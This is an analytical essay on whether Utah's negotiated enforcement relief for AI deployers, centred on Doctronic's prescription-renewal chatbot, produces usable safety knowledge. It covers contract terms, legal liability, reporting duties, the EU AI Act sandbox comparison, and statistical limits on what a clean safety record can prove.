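# Does Negotiated Liability Relief for AI Deployers Produce Usable Safety Knowledge?

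## The exchange of legal relief for information

In negotiated liability relief, a government agrees not to enforce certain rules for a limited time against a company that deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In return, the company reports to the government on how the system performs. Utah has gone furthest with such contracts. Since January 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals there under one of them.

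A patient verifies their identity on Doctronic's website and answers the chatbot's questions about their medicines and medical history. The software then looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy if nothing seems wrong, and otherwise refers the patient to one of the company's doctors. It may only renew a licensed clinician's existing prescriptions, so it cannot start anyone on a new drug or change a dose. A human doctor reviews every renewal in the first phase of the trial, but the company expects to drop that step later.

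State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, and software has no licence. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing therefore undertook to "forgo any enforcement action" over the chatbot's renewals for twelve months, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreed terms. Doctronic undertook to report every month. Under the published contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), each report must give the number of renewals the system granted and refused, the rate at which reviewing physicians agreed with it, and any complaints from users, along with redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. (The title still has the word "draft" in it, but the parties signed this text on 23 and 24 October 2025.)

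Doctronic is the deployer, meaning a company that puts an AI system into use with real customers, patients or clients, whether or not it built the system. The licensing division is a regulator, a public body that enforces the rules of a trade. The division gave up enforcement, its own power to punish conduct that a rule forbids. Utah's contract does not change civil liability, which is the duty to compensate people one has harmed and is enforced by the injured through lawsuits. A patient harmed by a bad renewal can therefore still take Doctronic to court. In this respect, "enforcement relief" describes what the state offers more accurately than "liability relief", which is misleading.

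### Rules written for people

Professional licensing assumes a person who trained for years, passed examinations and answers for mistakes. Some of the resulting rules, such as the prescribing laws, block AI products. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office), which negotiates the state's agreements, argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that most of the state's rules predate the technology, and that a rule can therefore stop a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent.

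Other rules are unclear. When the Office opened to the public in July 2024, Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's Department of Commerce, was asking which activities of a mental health chatbot require a licence. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that she called such questions "regulatory gray areas". A company in a grey area does not know whether it is breaking the law until the regulator acts.

Whether to keep a rule that blocks a product is often a question of fact. In its application, Doctronic argued that clinicians already renew many prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or by going through a standard list of questions. If so, requiring a licensed human does little for the patient. But a doctor renewing a prescription may also notice a side effect or an interaction with another drug. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board were concerned about those risks when they asked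 the state in March 2026 to halt the programme.

The regulator has little evidence with which to settle the matter. Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But the company's chief executive co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. Better evidence would have to come from automated renewals with real patients, which are unlawful under the current rule. Without that evidence, legislators have no good grounds for changing the rule. Enforcement relief is meant to solve this problem by letting a company run the renewals before the rule changes.

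### From London to Salt Lake City

A programme of this sort is usually called a regulatory sandbox. A regulator lets selected firms try a product on real users for a limited time, under special conditions. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of new drugs.

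The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, developed the idea in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015). It proposed a "safe space" in which businesses could test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". In one example, which resembles Doctronic's first phase ten years later, a firm offers automated investment advice to a limited number of customers, and human advisers review the advice before any transaction. The FCA could waive a rule for the test, authorise a firm for testing only, or issue a no-action letter, which states that the regulator does not intend to take enforcement action over a described product. The FCA warned that even then the firm would be liable to its customers.

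The FCA had mixed motives from the beginning. It wanted to build safeguards into new products before they reached a mass market, and its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes the scheme as an experiment for the regulator as well as for the firms. It also wrote in 2015 that the UK had to remain "an attractive market" to stay Europe's leading hub for financial technology. It expected most of the benefits, such as faster launches and easier access to investors' money, to go first to firms.

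The sandbox opened for applications in June 2016. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reports that more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted one by the early 2020s. In 2018 Arizona became the first American state to do so. Mark Brnovich, the attorney general whose office drafted the bill, complained that a start-up could spend months and tens of thousands of dollars on one state's rules. He hoped the sandbox would be "a catalyst for capital investment", according to *Arizona Becomes First State in U.S. to Offer Fintech Regulatory Sandbox*, published by his office.

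By 2021 Utah had separate sandboxes for financial technology, insurance and legal services, according to the Libertas Institute's *All-Inclusive Regulatory Sandbox*, which argues for another open to every industry. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 217* (2021) created that general sandbox and placed it in the Governor's Office of Economic Development. Supporters wanted economic growth and hoped that companies would move to Utah, while opponents feared weaker consumer protection, according to the American Action Forum's *Utah Regulatory Sandbox Proposal Is First of its Kind*. The Utah Office of Regulatory Relief, which runs the general sandbox, says that one of the sandbox's uses is gathering data for later regulatory change.

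### The Office and its three aims

The AI programme is housed elsewhere, in the Department of Commerce, which handles licensing and consumer protection. It grew out of a task force that Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss formed in June 2023 from legislative leaders, AI entrepreneurs, academics and state officials. Their bill, S.B. 149, which set up the Office within the department, passed unanimously and took effect on 1 May 2024.

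The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) partly tightens the law. A company accused of breaking consumer-protection law cannot defend itself by saying that an AI made the offending statement. The disclosure rules for licensed occupations specify that using generative AI does not excuse anyone from the occupation's requirements. But the bill also lets the Office relax such requirements by contract.

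Legislators called this power "regulatory mitigation" and listed modest forms of it: terms on when a company may have to pay users restitution, time to fix a violation before penalties start, and reduced fines. The list ends with "other terms" tailored to the technology, which left room for much broader relief. The promise of no enforcement made to Doctronic goes well beyond a reduced fine.

The Office can grant relief only if the regulator whose rule is at stake also signs the contract, which changes how the rule applies to that one company alone. Changing the rule for everyone is still up to the Legislature or the regulator. To inform such changes, the bill created the "Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory", a research programme within the Office. Every year, before 30 November, the Office must report its findings and any recommended legislation to a legislative committee. The bill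 provided no funding, and lawmakers set the chapter to expire after one year, though they have since kept and amended it.

The Office has three aims, which it adopted from the task force: observe and learn, protect the public, and foster innovation. These aims can conflict. When a trial goes badly, the result is valuable for learning, and publishing it protects people elsewhere, but it may also hurt the company and discourage others from applying in Utah. An agency that needs applicants therefore has a reason to set light terms and soften its findings, whether or not it does so. Learning can also conflict with protection, because a regulator can discover how a system fails with real patients only by allowing its use with them, and a rare harm may appear only after a great many patients have been exposed. Ahern sees a similar tension in financial sandboxes, where the regulator promotes new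 products while remaining responsible for limiting their risks.

Utah has already had one such dispute. Alan Smith, the physician who heads the medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that the board learned of the Doctronic programme from news reports of its launch. The Office now says the board plays a substantial part, and calls the exchange with the board "a feature of the arrangement rather than a problem with it". It takes new proposals to a working group of board members.

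### Two readings of the programme

Utah's officials mostly present the agreements as a way to gather evidence before making law. At the 2024 launch, Governor Spencer Cox noted that the Legislature meets for only 45 days a year, while AI changes constantly. According to StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab*, the Office's director, Zach Boyd, said the agreements would let it collect preliminary data on how people use generative AI. In *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence*, Cox and Busse (2025) write that the company gets temporary exemptions and "in exchange" accepts oversight, including reporting on outcomes. They warn against repeating the experience of social media, where in their view governments acted late and the harm lasted.

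Dave Barney, whose company ElizaChat was the first applicant, liked the trade. He said at the launch that firms normally expect more restrictions if they tell a regulator more, but that he expected fewer in this case. He also expected that telling the state more would give his company a better chance to "shape policy".

The European Union's AI Act has a similar aim. It requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox by August 2027, and its objectives for the sandboxes include "evidence-based regulatory learning," according to *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how such learning might work. But these sandboxes offer companies much less relief from the rules.

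The rival reading is that the agreements are mainly a way to attract companies, and much of the support for it also comes from officials. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still explained its innovation aim on its home page with the words "To attract innovative companies, Utah must demonstrate collaborative regulatory reform." S.B. 149 gave the learning laboratory four purposes, one of which was to encourage AI development in the state; the other three concern research, evaluation and recommendations. Moss, the bill's House sponsor, now runs the state's economic-development office. He speaks of "inviting the world's best innovators to build here in Utah" in Utah Policy's *Utah announces Pro-Human AI Task Force members*.

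Some of this language has since changed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now describes the same aim as helping a company work out openly whether an old rule forbids its product. In 2026 lawmakers replaced "encourage development" with "encourage responsible deployment" in the purposes now in the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program*. These changes are only weak evidence of a new purpose. The old wording was also weak evidence that recruitment came first, since politicians promise jobs when they launch almost any program.

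A single document can support both readings. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) promises to evaluate the system rigorously and share the findings publicly. In it, Busse praises the "supportive environment for companies like Doctronic AI". The document also notes that Arizona and Texas have AI sandboxes and that Wyoming is preparing one, so a company that dislikes Utah's terms may soon have other states to ask.

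The programme's growth also does not show whether Utah is learning quickly or mainly recruiting participants. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new health pilots in October 2026, and one participant, Nolla Health, is now authorised to diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved topical medicines. The state might well add pilots at that pace in either case.

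Both readings can be true, since a sandbox has to attract companies before regulators can observe anything. If the exchange works as a source of evidence, it should leave behind findings that outsiders can use, records of what went wrong, and rule changes that reach companies which never signed an agreement, even after the relief runs out. If it works mainly as recruitment, it would leave plenty of contracts and announcements but little else. Ahern notes a lack of empirical research on whether sandboxes are effective, so the evidence for either reading has to come largely from the record of the programmes themselves.

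## What the state gives up, and what it does not

All of Utah's concessions to Doctronic are in a two-page schedule at the back of their contract. Schedule A of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* allows the company's software to approve a prescription renewal for a patient who lives in Utah and send it to a Utah pharmacist, once it has verified the original prescription. That permission would be of little use by itself, because the renewal could still count as practising medicine without a licence. Three further clauses therefore list the provisions that the Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce.

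### What the licensing division will not enforce

The Division's broadest promise is not to act over "unlawful conduct" in Doctronic's renewals. Utah's licensing law uses that term for a category that includes practising a profession without a licence. The Division can still act over anything else the company does, including other services on the same website.

Another promise concerns the state's telehealth law, which governs clinicians who treat patients remotely. Doctronic's software must meet the same requirements as those clinicians, with large exceptions. A clinician must take and document the patient's history, and may not prescribe from an online questionnaire alone without an existing relationship with the patient. Doctronic satisfies both rules if it follows the workflow in its own proposal. The software does not have to hold a licence in good standing, or create a medical record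 and make it available to the patient.

The missing record could matter in a lawsuit, where the patient's chart is often the main evidence. Doctronic did promise in its proposal to log every decision the system makes and keep the logs available for review, but it did not say who could review them.

The remaining promise protects clinicians. Each renewal goes out under the name of a Doctronic clinician who, in the later phases, may never look at it. Lending their name this way could ordinarily lead to discipline, but the Division agreed not to enforce the rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against clinicians who do only that. The promise does not cover a clinician who speaks to the patient or to another provider.

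The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its published answers to common questions that its clinical agreements name licensed professionals who carry responsibility for the tool, and that the licensing standards for them "are untouched". This is misleading in the case of Doctronic's named prescribers. The standards still exist, but the body responsible for enforcing them has promised not to do so for this one activity.

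The main promise holds only while Doctronic keeps to the contract, including the safety protocol in its proposal and a list of about 190 approved drugs. If the software renewed a drug not on the list, the Division could again treat the renewal as unlicensed practice. If Doctronic breached the contract, the Office would probably talk to it first. The Office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the contract becomes void only if the Office finds the plan inadequate.

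### What stays in force

The Division is the only public body that gave anything up. Patients can still sue Doctronic, and under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract, every other part of Utah's government can still seek "any legally available remedy" from the company. For example, a consumer-protection agency could bring a case. Doctronic also agreed to bear the costs of any claim against the Office or the Division over Doctronic's work.

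The contract is stricter on privacy than the ordinary rules. It waives no privacy, cybersecurity or disclosure law, and Doctronic must follow the state's data-security policies as if it were a government body. The company may not sell users' data or use it for advertising, even after removing all identifying information. It also needs the Office's written approval to mention the agreement in advertising.

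Either the Office or Doctronic can end the contract at any time and for any reason, and the relief stops once one of them gives notice. On 21 April 2026, the heads of the Division and the Office replied to medical licensing board members who wanted the pilot suspended. Their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), says the Office "retains the absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if it misses its safety benchmarks. They declined to suspend it, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory, so the state's power to stop the pilot rests with the officials who approved it.

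The state therefore did not protect Doctronic from patients with good malpractice claims. For the first months of the pilot, though, Doctronic sought that protection from the patients themselves.

### The malpractice disclaimer

Utah promised only that its own contract would not take away patients' remedies. The contract did not stop Doctronic from asking patients to waive those remedies in its website's terms of service.

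The Office raised the problem on 6 May 2026, about four months after the launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) records that Doctronic's terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section denied that the service created any doctor–patient relationship, disclaimed liability for harm from delayed care, and capped damages at $200 or the user's last six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic's list of drugs includes blood thinners such as apixaban, so a patient who suffered a serious bleed after a careless renewal might have recovered only $200.

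A court might have refused to enforce such terms, but the Office did not want to rely on that. It reasoned that by helping to issue real prescriptions, Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It asked the company to delete the malpractice waiver without replacing it, to stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for renewals, and to lift the damages cap for claims about renewals.

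Doctronic made most of these changes within about two months. Doctronic's *The Terms of Service*, in a version from late June 2026, no longer has the malpractice sentence and recognises a relationship between the patient and a "physician of record". The Office had also asked Doctronic to stop applying the $200 cap. That cap no longer applies to renewals, but the company's total liability now cannot exceed its insurance cover. This partly meets the Office's request, because the terms don't tell patients how much that cover is.

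Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, in the version online in late November 2026, keeps that arrangement and some older restrictions. Users agree by default to individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge and jury, and they give up class actions. They can opt out of arbitration by written notice within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms. The company still excludes punitive and consequential damages as far as the law allows. So a patient harmed by a bad renewal still has a claim, but may well not bring it in open court. This affects learning as well as compensation, because arbitration usually doesn't leave the public file that a lawsuit does.

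Under the new terms, Doctronic also describes each renewal as the practice of medicine by the physician of record, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". A patient might therefore sue a doctor over a prescription the doctor never saw, even though the Division has promised not to discipline the doctor for it.

It is less clear whether the company itself would be held to the same legal standards as a doctor. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts "have not worked that out", mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it carries a malpractice policy covering the AI, and that this ensures the AI is held to a doctor's standards. But a policy that pays claims does not determine what standard a court will apply. In November 2026 the Office posted draft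 legislation that would make the company liable as a provider, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Until something like it passes, patients keep the right to bring a claim, but the state has not settled exactly what grounds they could win on.

### Federal drug and device law

Utah cannot waive federal law, and AI prescribing may conflict with it in more than one way. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, pharmacists may dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer them. The act also gives the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over medical devices, which can include software, and many devices need FDA permission before they can be sold.

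Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised both issues when Nolla Health began its acne pilot. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), she said that state sandboxes can relax state requirements "but not federal ones". She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review and received permission before the pilot started. She also asked whether an AI tool can prescribe or refill at all, or only licensed human physicians can. Her questions apply to Doctronic too.

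The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the licensed practitioner named on each prescription still issues it, either by approving it or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. That may satisfy the wording of the federal rule on prescribing. The argument will be weaker if the pilot moves from having a doctor read each renewal to having doctors check only a sample.

Whether the software counts as a medical device depends partly on an exemption Congress made for some software that supports clinicians' decisions, as long as the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software that renews a prescription before any clinician has looked at it seems unlikely to qualify. Researchers at Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that the FDA had largely sidestepped generative AI and had not yet authorised any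 generative model. They attributed this to such exemptions and to companies' efforts to keep their products from counting as devices.

Doctronic argues that its AI is practising medicine, which the states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press (2026) whether it had sought the FDA's permission. Its argument has some merit, since the FDA regulates products and generally leaves medical practice to the states. But the more the company presents its software as a practitioner, the more it needs a licence that no state gives to software. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has urged the FDA not to "look the other way".

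The Office replies that its agreements apply only to Utah's professional practice laws and rules, that the pilots do not interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction, and that it is working to coordinate with federal bodies. Gerke, however, was asking whether the companies are complying with federal law, not whether Utah is overriding it. The Doctronic contract leaves compliance to the company, which must obtain any federal permits it needs and show them to the Office on request. If the FDA decided that the software was an unauthorised device, the company could not use Utah's promise as a defence.

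### The statute after H.B. 320

Doctronic signed its contract under the 2024 law. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), or H.B. 320, rewrote much of that law, effective 6 May 2026.

The only basis in the old law for Doctronic's complete freedom from enforcement was the "other terms" at the end of the list of permitted relief. Under the new definition, an agreement explicitly "permits a participant to use or deploy" AI despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it. The agreement must also contain at least one of several kinds of terms, including a cure period (time to fix a violation before penalties start), lower civil fines, and other conditions suited to the technology, such as safeguards and reporting.

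Lawmakers deleted restitution to users from the old list. It was the only item that concerned money for the people harmed, so removing it moves the programme further from civil liability.

The agency's head must now sign for the regulator. H.B. 320 also extends the programme to the rules of courts, public schools and universities, and local governments. The programme could cover legal services, for example, because Utah's courts decide who may practise law.

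A company that is unsure whether a rule applies to it can now ask for a "joint interpretation agreement", in which the Office and the regulator set out how the rule applies to its product. Such an agreement suits the grey areas that worried Busse in 2024 better than a waiver, since a company may not need relief from a rule once it knows what the rule requires.

Either kind of agreement can initially last up to 12 months, and the Office may grant two 12-month extensions, for a maximum of three years. The old law allowed one extension, and so does Doctronic's contract. The Office had said it would have to decide whether to continue that contract beyond its first term, which ended in October 2026. A month after the term ended, Doctronic's terms of service still referred to the agreement as current.

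H.B. 320 also requires the Office to carry out "regular audits" of each company's use of AI while an agreement is in force, but it does not set how often or require the Office to publish the results. At the same time, lawmakers removed the Office's duty to work with participants on benchmarks and assess the outcomes of their participation. This looks like a step backwards for learning, although the Office still reports to legislators each year.

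The law requires a company to show that it has enough money to meet its obligations during the trial, but does not require insurance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its agreements require companies either to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to insure themselves, and bar them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Neither condition appears in the contract that Doctronic signed in October 2025, or in the changes to that contract that the Office lists in the document where it describes these conditions. The Office may be describing its newer agreements. If so, it probably learned something about drafting from the dispute over Doctronic's terms.

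### What Doctronic reports, and who can read it

In return for the relief, Doctronic must submit monthly reports under its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. These must include figures on renewals and agreement rates, and trends that the company's own doctors have noticed. The company must also provide benchmark results for each phase of the pilot and report any "adverse health outcome" from a renewal that it becomes aware of. Within 30 days of the contract's end, it must submit a final report covering incidents of harm, complaints and any legal action against it.

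The duty to report harm has two weaknesses. It covers only what Doctronic finds out, and a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. It also has no deadline. The Office has since tightened the duty for pilots such as Nolla Health's, in which the AI diagnoses and treats. Severe adverse events in those pilots must be reported to state regulators within 24 hours, and human doctors must then go back to reviewing every case.

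Patients can also complain directly to the Office, so it does not depend entirely on the company to learn about problems. Before a renewal begins, Doctronic must give each user a phone number or web address for complaints to the state.

The reporting duties can also change, since Doctronic must meet them "unless the Office determines otherwise in writing". According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page about the pilot, the two sides agreed to adjust the scope of the data during the pilot's first three months. They put core safety measures first and left economic and public-health outcomes for later. That order is defensible, but the Office tells the public that anyone can see what a company must report by reading its agreement, and Doctronic's agreement was not a complete guide.

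The monthly and final reports go to the Office. Doctronic promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the state medical board, and in April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce invited the board to review pilot data as it arrived. The public has no such promise, and the contract does not require anyone to publish the reports.

Anyone else has to rely on Utah's public-records law, the Government Records Access and Management Act. The contract provides only that "certain records" held by the Office may be open to the public. The Office agreed to classify Doctronic's application as a protected record, which the general public cannot normally see, although it published the company's proposal as part of the contract. The records law also lets a business claim protection for trade secrets, and for commercial information whose release would unfairly damage its competitive position.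 A company could try to withhold a table of its product's errors on the second ground. The Office publishes summaries of Doctronic's reports, and its annual report to legislators is public, but both contain only what the Office chose to include.

### The European alternative

The European Union offers companies less relief and requires more paperwork from its regulators. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a company in a national AI sandbox agrees on a plan with the supervising authority. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act. This protection covers breaches of data-protection law and other rules only if the authorities responsible for them took part in the supervision. The company remains liable for damage to third parties, as Doctronic does.

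A European sandbox offers narrower relief than Utah does because it removes only the fine. Utah expressly permitted Doctronic to do something that the law reserves for licensed people. A European sandbox gives no such permission, and the authority can suspend testing if it finds a significant risk that the company cannot reduce.

Europe's reporting duties fall on the regulator as well as the company. When a company leaves the sandbox, the authority must write an exit report on the company's activities, the results and the lessons. In Utah, by contrast, Doctronic writes its own final report. The European exit report may not become public, because publication requires the consent of both the company and the authority. The annual reporting duty is stronger. Each authority must report on incidents, good practice and lessons learned, and put the report or a summary of it online.

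It will take time to find out how well this works. Member states have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year longer than the Act originally allowed. The first annual report is due one year after a sandbox opens, so a country that waits until the deadline will not have to report before August 2028.

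## What counts as usable safety knowledge

Doctronic's monthly reports and Europe's exit reports both give information to a regulator. That information makes other people safer only if it becomes usable safety knowledge. Usable safety knowledge means findings about harm or its prevention that are sound and public enough for someone outside the agreement to act on, such as a hospital considering similar software or a regulator in another state.

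Suppose, for example, that a state lets one company's software set patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, in return for monthly reports. Clinics adjust each patient's dose after regular blood tests, because too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little lets clots form. At first, a nurse checks the software's decisions. The trial could produce five kinds of output.

| Output | Example from the invented trial |
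| --- | --- |
| Data a regulator receives | A spreadsheet lists 400 dose changes, of which the nurse endorsed 392. |
| A published finding | A public report gives 14 serious bleeds a year per 1,000 patients using the software, against 11 at ordinary clinics. |
| An incident report | A woman of 81 bled after starting an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin. The software had never asked about new medicines. |
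| A changed condition in one company's agreement | The regulator requires this company's software to ask about new medicines before every dose change. |
| A rule change for everyone | The state requires every warfarin service, human or automated, to ask the same question. |

The regulator could receive the spreadsheet every month and still not learn of the problem, because the spreadsheet has no column for bleeds and a nurse who also forgot to ask about antibiotics would have endorsed the dangerous dose. Someone has to notice the bleed, trace its cause and write it down. The regulator might then fix the problem quietly in the company's contract, which would protect only that company's patients. A rule for all companies requires a further decision, often by people who have never seen the data.

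*MARLA* describes a similar case at a bank in Luxembourg, where researchers tested the customer-service chatbot for bias using more than a hundred challenges written by the bank's staff. They found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filter refused some requests linked to particular communities while accepting very similar ones linked to others. The bank decided to adjust the chatbot. The AI Act's formal reporting duties don't cover this kind of fault, although the researchers expect it to recur in other companies' systems. Outsiders can learn from the case because the researchers published it.

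Regulators can also change a rule without any finding to support the change. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) describes a survey in which about half of regulators said that live testing had led to changed regulations. But some of the policymakers interviewed credited open discussion with firms and the accompanying guidance, neither of which requires a sandbox. A new rule is therefore better evidence that officials acted than that a trial taught them anything about harm.

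Counting only changes to formal rules is also too narrow. The *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a guide for regulators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), notes that trials rarely lead to immediate new regulation. More often, regulators revise their guidance and advice. If revised guidance reaches companies outside the trial, it should count as a rule change.

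### How researchers define regulatory learning

Academics call the wider process "regulatory learning". MARLA stands for its five stages: map, assess, report, learn and adapt. Lawyers and engineers first turn a legal requirement into something they can test. They run the test and report the results in a form that others can compare with their own. Regulators then pool the lessons and revise guidance, standards or law. Even the early stages can be instructive; for example, people designing a test may find that nobody has an adequate way to check a requirement for a given type of system.

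*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) looks at where this learning happens and classifies learning activities by the protection at stake, the type of AI system and the kind of activity. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) discusses the infrastructure regulators would need to turn isolated test data into signals they can use at scale.

Such frameworks are less useful for judging whether anyone has learned anything. MARLA's case studies show that its five stages can describe real events, but according to the paper, showing that using them improved the outcome would require a controlled comparison. Existing measurements mostly concern outcomes other than learning. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a review of ten years of financial sandboxes, Allen (2025) found that the empirical studies measured firms' success in raising money and obtaining patents. Those figures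 don't show whether regulation improved.

The OECD's more practical advice is for regulators to collect baseline data before a trial starts, agree in advance what would count as success, and record information in a standard form. At the end, they should ask whether the results are strong enough to support or disprove the original hypothesis. The OECD also warns that a "successful" test is one that ran as planned. Completing a sandbox trial therefore does not by itself show that a company's product is safe.

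### The tests a finding must pass

A finding about a system's safety should pass six tests before an outsider relies on it. The number of cases examined should be known, because one bleed among 200 patients is a much higher rate than one among 200,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that readers should ask how long the study lasted and how thoroughly researchers looked for harm.

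Usable safety knowledge also needs a comparison, usually with ordinary human practice. In the warfarin trial, the rate of 14 bleeds per 1,000 patients is hard to interpret without knowing that ordinary clinics had 11. The two groups of patients also have to be similar. Software that passes difficult cases to a doctor, as Doctronic's does, keeps the easier ones and may look safer than the doctor for that reason alone.

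The finding must measure harm, not only agreement. An agreement rate like the one Doctronic reports is easy to collect but can be misleading, because the reviewer may make the same mistake as the software or may be wrong when the software is right. The rate also doesn't distinguish serious disagreements from trivial ones. The nurse in the warfarin trial rejected eight doses out of 400, but that count doesn't show how much harm, if any, those eight doses would have caused.

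Agreement could still be useful as a stand-in for harm. In drug trials, a stand-in measure supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this principle to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. So before anyone treats 98% agreement as evidence of safety, someone should check that patients come to less harm when agreement is high.

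Someone without a stake in the result should review the finding. The company has a stake, and the regulator may have one too. Allen argues that an agency that admits a firm to its sandbox becomes partly responsible for the firm's success and can turn into its "cheerleader". Officials who get most of their information from industry may also come to see the product as the industry does, which Allen calls "cognitive capture". For complex trials, the OECD suggests commissioning an independent evaluator, such as a university or a consultancy. Commissioning one costs money, and Utah's founding bill provided no funding.

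The finding must be public. The OECD recommends publishing all data and reports, but an OECD study of AI sandboxes and innovation hubs in Asia found that they differ widely in how much they disclose. Companies worry about their trade secrets, often with good reason, but many safety lessons can be shared without revealing any. For example, a regulator could publish the lesson about antibiotics without revealing how the warfarin software works, or even which company made it.

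Finally, the finding must still be relevant to other systems after the company updates its model. *MARLA* notes that a system may have changed substantially by the time European standards reflect the lessons from testing it. If one version of the warfarin software misreads "5.0 mg" as 50 mg, a report of that error may be obsolete within months. The antibiotic lesson would last longer, because patients forget to mention new medicines whichever software they use. Error rates should therefore be published with the version tested and measured again after a major update.

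Relevance also depends on which firms take part. Allen points out that sandboxes attract neither firms that designed their products to comply with existing law nor firms that claim the law does not apply to them. A regulator that generalises from sandbox participants may be badly wrong about both kinds of firm.

An incident report does not need to pass all of these tests. It includes no error rate and usually no comparison, but if it is public and convincingly explains what caused a single bleed, that may be enough for another company to add a question to its software.

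### What a clean record can prove

Companies often report that no serious harm has occurred. How reassuring this is depends on the number of cases. Suppose each case carries the same unknown risk of harm, *p*, and the cases are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

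For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Doctronic's pilot uses a threshold of 250 renewals. After 250 cases without serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 3/250, or 1.2%. Software that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have a 78% chance of getting through 250 cases without seriously harming anyone. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without serious harm, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

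Surgeons have made this mistake before. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the same rule, which James Hanley had popularised in 1983, to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

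The bound applies to the average case, and an average can hide a dangerous subgroup. Drug-safety specialists also use the rule for subgroups such as patients of a particular age or sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only five of 250 clean renewals were for a blood thinner, the record could not rule out a harm rate of 45% for that drug. (With so few cases one has to solve the first equation exactly, since 3/*n* is too rough.)

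The renewals may also not be independent. A pharmacy database that goes down for an afternoon may cause dozens of bad renewals at once, and a month without problems is weak evidence about the next outage. Several renewals for the same patient add less information than the same number for different patients.

An absence of reports may also mean only that harms went unreported. *Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example: if 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare, but the same report from only 10% of them is much weaker evidence. The same reasoning applies to a company that counts only the harms it hears about. If it hears about one in ten, 3,000 cases without a known harm put the upper bound on the harm rate at 1% rather than 0.1%. A regulator that wants the tighter bound has to pay for follow-up, such as calling patients or checking hospital records.

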